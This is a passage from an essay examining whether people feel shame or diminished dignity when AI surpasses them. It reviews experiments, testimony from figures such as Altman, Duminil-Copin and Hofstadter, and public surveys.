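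Watching the AI also made people a little less proud of their own later games, by 0.14 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a designer from the middle of the group to roughly the 44th percentile. The effect is uncertain, because a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty even if watching made no difference, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. They found no significant change in how much people enjoyed the work or how much they would pay to do it. Across the experiment, 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of what they had made, and 43% said they were extremely proud.

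After watching the AI, people made more creative and more polished games but took less pride in them. Their pride should have risen if they were judging their work against their own earlier efforts, so they had probably begun to judge it against the AI's. They also became less willing to pay to have their game on a public website, by 0.13 standard deviations, but not significantly less willing to pay for a private link to it. Disappointment alone would give them reason to value both less, so the difference suggests shame, which would make them mind the website most because other people could see their game there.

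That result is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing Promethean shame, but it is still not very close. The difference between the website and the link could easily be chance. More importantly, no participants watched a brilliant human designer instead. Amateurs may well feel less proud of their own work after watching any expert, human or machine. Without that comparison, the result supports only the claim that people think less of their work after seeing better work.

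The recent experiments therefore only partly support the early ones. Being outdone or replaced by a machine seems to hurt less than being outdone or replaced by a person, as long as people can think of the machine as a different sort of thing or as bad at what they care about. They do mind when it beats them at something they had expected to win.

### Redefining what is human

The next experiments study a threat to humans as a group rather than a loss to the participants themselves. The threat is that machines are erasing what makes humans distinct. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed 182 people photographs of one of three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots looked nothing like people, humanoids had heads and limbs but were obviously machines, and androids closely copied the human body. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with four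 statements, such as that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence".

Average agreement was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between mechanical robots and androids is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, much larger than anything in the computer-game market. But 4 was the neutral point, so on average people disagreed that even the androids did such damage. In a second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three kinds, and the androids averaged 4.16, just above neutral. The students also said that the androids blurred the line between humans and machines, which partly accounted for the damage they saw.

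Ferrari and colleagues averaged the statement about the value of human existence with three others, about harm to relationships, use for evil purposes and robots soon controlling humans. A high score may therefore partly reflect a fear of danger, which would not apply to a machine stipulated to be benevolent. The photographs also showed little about what the robots could do. People attributed more of a mind to the androids than to the other robots, but it was the androids' human appearance, not this difference, that explained why people found them more damaging. A superintelligence running in a data centre would not look human. Other researchers have found that people see a greater threat to human identity in robots that act more independently, which is closer to the case in dispute.

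Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reading about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. They listed 20 human attributes, some that people think AI shares, such as using logic and language, and some that people think it lacks, such as personality, morality and relationships. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the attributes people think AI lacks as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

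Something similar happens in judgements of art. According to *Moving the Goal Posts*, people who had first evaluated a sculpture made by AI gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they then rated one made by a human. Critics on Artnet and users of Reddit's art forums shifted in the same direction after OpenAI released ChatGPT, although other changes in those years could have contributed.

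People who leave logic out of their definition of being human after learning that software can use it may be acting defensively, as someone who loses at chess might decide that chess never tested intelligence. A more charitable explanation is that they are naming what other things lack, which is a reasonable way to answer a question about what is essential to being human. An experiment could test these explanations by having some participants read that crows reason logically. If they changed their definition just as much, they would only be describing how humans differ from other things. If people changed it only for machines that might replace them, defensiveness would be the better explanation.

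Not everyone defends the boundary between humans and machines. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) studied people who had been introduced to ChatGPT. According to pilyoung's summary in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, these people came to question whether the human mind was unique in its abilities and even in its capacity to feel. Neither defending the boundary nor questioning it is shame, because a person can raise or lower her view of humanity without feeling that anything is wrong with herself.

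### What would show bias

Critics who call the objection to superintelligence vanity must show more than that people mind being surpassed. Their case would be stronger if people's reactions depended on morally irrelevant features of the rival. If a robot seems to lower the value of human life mainly because it has skin and hair, for example, that impression is poor evidence that it does. Ferrari and colleagues come closest to showing that reactions depend on such features.

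Bias is harder to identify when people judge art labelled as AI-made. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when they thought AI had made it. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they already believed that only humans can be creative. Some of this need not be bias, since a reader may reasonably care whether a poem about grief came from somebody who had grieved. But the lower creativity ratings do look like prejudgment, because the artwork was the same and the AI label lowered the ratings more among people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness.

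The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market showed no such preference for human work. The researchers told only some of them who had designed each game. Buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two groups was well within chance. Buyers who had not been told could not guess who had designed the games, while those who had been told remembered correctly for 93% of them. Even buyers who had just designed games themselves did not pay extra for the human ones. People may favor human work when asked to admire a painting but not when they want brief entertainment.

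Some reactions also depend on things that do matter morally. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, participants saw highly capable robots after reading about either an orderly society or a disordered one with inadequate laws. Seeing the robots made people more supportive of strict hierarchies at work, but only if they had read about the disordered society. The state of the law can explain that difference, while the robots' abilities cannot. A republican such as Pettit would ask whether the law lets anyone hold the owners of powerful machines to account.

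Advertising an AI product as better than humans can provoke fears about human identity, according to the American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans*. Companies can reduce these fears by stressing that the AI is not conscious and is superior only at particular tasks. People who respond to these reassurances are not being irrational, because both bear on whether humanity has really lost first place among minds. A benevolent superintelligence, being truthful, could not say that it was superior only at particular tasks.

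Nobody has yet run what would be the most informative experiment here. It would have every participant lose to a machine in the same way, while separately varying how human the machine looks and how its owner behaves. The owner might jeer at the losers, for instance, or ask them what the machine should be used for. If people felt equally lowered by a polite owner and a jeering one, but much more lowered by a machine with a face, the charge of bias would be hard to resist. If the owner's conduct made most of the difference, people would be responding mainly to what makes humiliation fitting. Even the first result, like the debunking argument, would discredit the feeling only as evidence.

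### From an hour to a lifetime

The first group of game designers typically spent 54 minutes on the whole study, whereas the mathematician in the earlier example spent ten years on her conjecture. A person who loses at poker in a scenario can also remind himself that he is a good cook, but a superintelligence would surpass him at cooking too. Researchers can't take away every such consolation in a laboratory, or make anyone grow up without them.

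Longer exposure to a superior machine could weaken these effects or strengthen them. People may get used to the machine, as they got used to calculators. PsyPost's *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?* reports that people feel less creative when they use AI for creative tasks, but that those with more practice are more confident in their creative work with AI. This may be because practice builds confidence or because confident people practise more. A designer who loses a little pride after one demonstration might lose much more after twenty years of them, or might stop losing any after the first week.

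An experiment lasting years would test the welfare claim much better, but it would still measure only how people feel, which cannot show whether the feeling is fitting.

A much better machine would not necessarily produce the same feelings more strongly. In research reported by PsyPost, participants saw a robot that danced and seemed to have emotions, and then rated how cold and mechanical, or how crude and animal-like, people are. When the robot's abilities were close to a human's, participants rated people as less human than before. When the researchers said it had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, the effect reversed, and participants rated people as more human. The robot's superhuman ability was vision rather than intelligence, and the participants were judging people in general rather than themselves. Still, if a machine far beyond human reach makes people seem more human to one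 another, human pride may suffer most while machines are only slightly ahead.

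## Testimony and surveys about being surpassed

By 2026, some people had seen AI systems match or pass them outside any experiment, at work they had done for years, and several of them described how it felt. When Garry Kasparov lost to a computer at chess in 1997 and Lee Sedol lost to one at Go in 2016, each was a single champion losing at a game.

Nobody collected these statements systematically, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: what the speaker lost, before whom the speaker feels lowered, whether income is at stake, and whether the feeling lasted. Someone who feels small beside a program may have something like Promethean shame, while someone who feels small before the company that owns it is closer to complaining of humiliation. A speaker with no money to lose is easier to interpret than one who fears for her salary. A feeling that lasts for years supports the welfare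 claim much better than one that passes within hours.

### Sam Altman's app

On 2 February 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on X about building an app with Codex, his company's coding agent. He had enjoyed it until he asked Codex to suggest new features and found at least a couple of its ideas better than his own. "I felt a little useless and it was sad," he wrote. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Why AI's biggest champions are feeling "useless" and "sad" over the boom* (2026) both quote this line, and Axios also includes the end of the post. Altman was sure that people would find better ways to spend their time and new ways to be useful to each other, but he felt "nostalgic for the present".

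By Anders's standard, Altman is one of the few people who can honestly say "we made it", yet he still felt small beside the product, so helping to make something does not guarantee feeling proud beside it. But a person can feel useless without feeling defective, as a substitute who never gets off the bench does. Altman also described his feeling publicly, whereas Anders expected ashamed people to hide. A chief executive who says that his product has better ideas than he does is also promoting the product.

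On the same day, the programmer Aditya Agarwal, a founder of a health app, described feeling both wonder and loss after coding with Claude. "Something I was very good at is now free and abundant," he wrote, adding that he was happy but disoriented. He can program as well as before, but his skill has lost the scarcity that gave it status and market value. Axios points out that executives like these probably have enormous financial safety nets. The employees whose panic attacks and quiet grief Fortune mentions may not, and some of their grief may be about wages.

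### Mathematicians after the October release

The most intense distress came from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed results on hundreds of open problems. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, in 2022, said on French radio that he had cried that night and woken his daughter. According to Jagran Josh's *'Annihilated My Research Area'*, the papers covered 16 questions he had long been working on. He said OpenAI had annihilated his field and "wanted to prove they could massacre us".

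Duminil-Copin describes people who set out to crush other people, rather than a feeling of stupidity beside the model. If he is right about them, they humiliated him in Margalit's sense. It is hard to know whether he is right. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians and published the results with a procedure for corrections. But *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, in The Indian Express, reports a reply from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The association said the same advisory group had begun its first statement by telling companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. It called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Its complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" is the objection about consent, now made by people who have a real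 research programme to lose.

He was already distressed before the October release. In an essay published shortly before OpenAI claimed another famous result in September, he wrote that AI proofs were destroying the mathematical landscape and that each explosion made it harder to live there, according to Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku*. By the week after the October release, he had told the French mathematical society that all his research directions were now solved, according to AFP's *Un "choc"*.

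The French magazine article *Maths et IA*, in Revue21, finds some wounded pride in the mathematicians' anxiety and calls it "la honte prométhéenne", Anders's Promethean shame, but adds that their protest is about more than ego. The diagnosis is the journalist's, and none of the mathematicians quoted describes themselves this way. Naomi Sweeting, a 29-year-old at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells the magazine that the essence of mathematics is banging your head against a wall for months, and that she wants to understand how to reach an answer, not to have it. A machine that gives her the answer spoils this much as a stranger spoils a crossword by filling it in, which is a reason to be annoyed but not ashamed.

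For younger mathematicians it is harder to separate the feeling from the money. In August, after OpenAI had released an earlier set of ten results, the doctoral student Tasmin Chu wrote that the news had ruined her morning. In *Mathematicians need to act*, she was struck most by how little the results had cost to produce, about $2,000. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* cites Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who suggested that the October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of many people early in their careers. A student in that position has lost the thesis she was going to use to apply for jobs.

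In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Kirwin Hampshire, who hopes to become a mathematician, expects that nobody will pay people to prove theorems that a machine proves better. But he mourns discovery itself, which he thinks has been one way for humans to encounter the divine. Some mathematicians console themselves that people will still be able to understand and appreciate the machine's proofs. Hampshire compares this to telling an author that she may comment on books for the rest of her life but never write one. He also wants the people building these systems to "look me in the eye and acknowledge our shared humanity". This comes close to Pettit's test of whether people can face each other as equals, though Hampshire applies it to the builders rather than the machine.

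Hampshire bases part of his argument on the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible book. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, uses the same image to reach the opposite conclusion. In an essay quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he writes that a mathematician let loose in a library of every proof, with guides to explain them, would be "unbelievably excited" and start work at once. Litt cares most about understanding, which the library offers in abundance, whereas Hampshire wants to find what nobody has found. The library would make that impossible even if dead human mathematicians had written every page. This is a serious loss, but it does not depend on being outranked, so the charge of vanity does not fit Hampshire well.

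### Surprise, vindication and delight

OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that a model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that nobody can solve certain problems without trying almost every combination, as with a padlock whose code is lost. In AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, three computer scientists answer the same direct question about how they felt. OpenAI had asked all three to check its result, and two of them had proposed the hypothesis. Ramamohan Paturi says that he was surprised and that the work built on the hypothesis would not be wasted. Ryan Williams, who had been one of its best-known sceptics, felt vindicated. Russell Impagliazzo was less cheerful, and would much have preferred the discoverer to be a human who could explain the reasoning and whose hand he could shake.

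In the experiments on job loss, a human rival hurt people's self-worth more than a robot did. But Impagliazzo would have welcomed one. He missed having a colleague and apparently was not thinking about his self-worth. This supports Laing's suggestion that the harm lies in lost connection. If Laing is right, a world where machines make discoveries alone would be lonelier but not degrading.

Other mathematicians built new work on AI's results. One of OpenAI's August results was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. It closed a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it. Thom tells The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), that AI solves problems in a very clever way but that the new concepts emerged when humans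 engaged with the proof. He is describing work he had just done, even if a suspicious reader might say he is changing the standard because AI has met it, as people in the experiments on art did.

Some people reacted to the October release like a crowd watching an athlete break a record. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote "Are you kidding me?" about a result on the Riemann hypothesis and said it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Steven Strogatz compared a faster method of multiplying matrices to Bob Beamon's record long jump. Neither man had necessarily hoped to solve these problems himself, which may have made the results easier to enjoy.

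The reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their world congress in July 2026 and was surprised to find many of them optimistic. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that people would study mathematics differently but still get the same joy from it. A graduate student who pays $200 a month for an AI system said he was more motivated to read because he could use it to go straight to the results he needed. These conversations took place more than two months before the October release, and most of the optimists expected machines to keep helping them rather than replace them. They had not yet had Duminil-Copin's experience, so we cannot learn from them how people feel when they have it.

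Optimism also seems to depend on seniority. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that mathematicians earlier in their careers were generally more anxious because they were less established. This suggests that many people are distressed more by insecurity about work than by being surpassed, which should hurt the best mathematicians most because they have the highest standing to lose. Duminil-Copin's case shows, however, that a secure position does not always prevent distress.

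### Grieving for the species

Douglas Hofstadter has been alarmed for longer than anyone else in this section. He wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a celebrated book about minds and patterns, and he composes for the piano. According to his former student Melanie Mitchell, in 2014 he told a room of Google engineers about EMI, a program that wrote beautiful music in the style of famous composers. He said that it terrified him, and that humans would be "relics" if people made computers smarter than themselves.

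By 2023 Hofstadter's fear had spread beyond music. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says it is conceivable that AI systems will destroy humanity. Even if they do not, he says, humanity will become "a very small phenomenon" compared with something that people understand no better than cockroaches understand people. He thought about this every day, and it depressed him. The interview video's chapter list, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, includes the heading "I feel diminished, inferior", but the video's editor chose that heading, so it is weaker evidence than the interview itself.

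This is the clearest testimony for the later dignity claim, because Hofstadter distinguishes the danger from the diminishment and is troubled by both. It also has a trace of Promethean shame. In June 2025, he told Horgan (2025) in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* that he was still very frightened and that humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas after designing its own successors.

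In the same interview, Hofstadter says that beauty is the supreme goal of his life. He plays the piano every day, has written about 40 pieces, makes visual art and dances a lot of salsa at what he calls a "very amateurish level", which he says still counts 100 per cent as a pursuit of beauty. His own days stayed full even though he had felt for more than a decade that humanity was shrinking. He does not need to be a good dancer to think dancing worthwhile, and that thought might give him the comfort he denies humanity.

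Fouad Laroui, a novelist who studied engineering, also grieves for the species. In *Maudite IA, laisse Riemann tranquille!* he remembers lecturers telling students that one of them might solve a great open problem one day, and the shiver that went through the room. He calls it "the honour of our species" to have proved fundamental theorems. If a human genius had solved this one, he writes, champagne corks would have popped all over the world. Laroui had never expected to solve it himself, so the loss did not affect his own rank. He directs his anger at the company, which he calls an enemy of the human race.

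In *The month AI conquered math* (2026), the writer Alberto Romero says he might stop writing if AI did to literature what it had done to mathematics. This defeat is still hypothetical for him, since he also says that language models write terrible essays. His fear shows what writing means to him, but people are often poor at predicting how long a loss will hurt.

### The statements side by side

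| Speaker | What was lost | Before whom the speaker feels lowered | Income at stake | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Having the best ideas for his app | Perhaps Codex, his own product | No | Unknown |
| Agarwal | The scarcity of his skill | Nobody | Probably not | Unknown |
| Duminil-Copin | Sixteen questions and his plans for research | OpenAI | Apparently not | More than a month |
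| Chu | Confidence in the future of her field | Nobody in particular | Probably | At least a day |
| Hampshire | The chance to discover something new | The builders of AI | Yes, but secondary | Days at least |
| Sweeting | The struggle towards an answer | Nobody | She does not raise it | Unknown |
| Paturi | A hypothesis he had helped to propose | Nobody | He does not raise it | Unknown |
| Williams | Nothing | Nobody | He does not raise it | Unknown |
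| Impagliazzo | A human discoverer to talk to | Nobody | He does not raise it | Unknown |
| Thom | Little, and he gained a new paper | Nobody | He does not raise it | Unknown |
| Laroui | An honour of the species | OpenAI | No | About a month |
| Hofstadter | Humanity's importance | The machines humans are making | No | More than ten years |

Only Altman and Hofstadter come close to feeling diminished by a machine, and neither says he is ashamed. The angriest people are angry with companies. This fits Margalit's view that it is people who humiliate people, but it may also be because it is easy to be angry with a rich company and sounds odd to resent a piece of mathematics.

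The last column is the weakest because most of these people spoke once, within days of the news, and nobody appears to have asked them again. Litt is a partial exception. He wrote his cheerful essay about the library in February 2026 and gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices in August. He told The Washington Post that the extreme outcome he had described was unlikely but that mathematicians urgently needed to adapt. A person's mood can evidently darken as machines improve, so a statement made in October may be out of date by the end of the year.

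### Who gets quoted

Reporters look for people who speak well about strong feelings. A Fields medallist who weeps in Paris makes headlines in India, while Williams's pleasure appears only as the word "smile" in brackets after his answer. Anyone who learns about mathematicians from headlines will probably think they are more miserable than they are. The reporter at the July congress corrected for this a little by also interviewing people whose reactions were not dramatic.

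Shame may distort the record in the opposite direction. Grief and anger earn sympathy, and an angry open letter can attract signatures from more than two dozen Fields medallists. It is much harder to tell a journalist, "I saw the proof and felt stupid." Revue21 gave two young mathematicians false names, and one of them speaks of terror at being overtaken, but he attributes it to the older elite at a famous Paris school. He may be right about them, though people also find it easier to see an embarrassing feeling in others than in themselves.

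After the October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his nine-year-old son had been taunting the boy's mother, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. "Mommy, I heard you got cooked!" the boy said. Aaronson, her husband, confirms that she had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. His account gives their son's words and his own view of the day but nothing from Moshkovitz herself, so readers will be tempted to attribute feelings to her, much as Anders did to T.

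The speakers also have a stake in the dispute. Altman sells AI, and members of the Association for Human Mathematics have promised to avoid it. François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École normale supérieure in Paris, tells AFP that he is not at all pessimistic about the field. He is also an unpaid member of the group that advises OpenAI. These interests don't make the statements insincere, but people with no stake had less reason to speak.

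An anonymous questionnaire would address several of these difficulties. A researcher could ask everyone who had published on the problems in the October release whether they had felt ashamed, angry, relieved or delighted, and ask again a year later. If many privately reported shame that nobody had admitted in public, the evidence for Anders's view would be much stronger than it is now.

### What surveys ask

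Surveys depend less on eloquence than testimony does, because pollsters choose whom to question. Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,005 American adults from 17 to 20 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It asked how AI would affect 12 human traits over the following decade. For "self-identity, meaning and purpose in life", 42% expected the impact to be more negative and 9% more positive, according to the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). For people's confidence in their own native abilities, the figures were 43% and 17%.

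The survey also asked about "the essence of being human". 41% expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure. Only 25% expected changes mostly for the worse, though that was more than the 9% who expected them mostly for the better.

The university had asked technology experts about the same traits a few months earlier. According to *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, it asked how the "coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect "key aspects of humans' capacity and behavior by 2035", compared with when people were not "operating with advanced AI tools". Most of the experts expected mostly negative change in nine of the 12 traits, including confidence in native abilities and the sense of identity and purpose. *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* reports that the public was more pessimistic, expecting more harm than good in all 12.

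That wording compares people who use AI tools with people who do not. Someone who relies on satellite navigation for ten years may lose confidence in her sense of direction, and if she foresees this, she will report a negative effect on native abilities even if she does not feel outranked by the device. The answers mostly concern how people will use AI and how using it will affect them, so they cannot show how many people would be bothered by a superior mind that left their own abilities intact.

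The 12 traits don't include status or dignity, and neither survey asked about being surpassed. Experts raised those ideas only in comments they added. One warned that people "may lose the exceptionalism of biological life", according to the center's account of an Elon University summit. Another contribution, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, has a title about how people can retain a sense of human dignity. But in the center's extract, Seth calls language models fundamentally limited and even flawed, so his concern is unlikely to come from being outclassed by them.

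The experts who replied are also a poor guide to what experts in general think. *Elon University: Being Human in 2035* (2025), a podcast summary of their answers, calls the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing" of technology pioneers, builders and analysts. People who already worry about what AI will do to humanity have more reason to reply than people who seldom think about it. Many of the respondents also make their living from the technology or from commenting on it, unlike most of the public.

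Both surveys ask for predictions about people in general. In the experiments on job loss, outsiders and workers tended to disagree about which replacement was worse, so predictions about other people's purpose may be wrong in the same way. A better survey would ask people about themselves and describe the benevolent case, in which their safety and income are secure. It would ask separately whether they would feel ashamed, whether their lives would be worse and whether anyone had wronged them.
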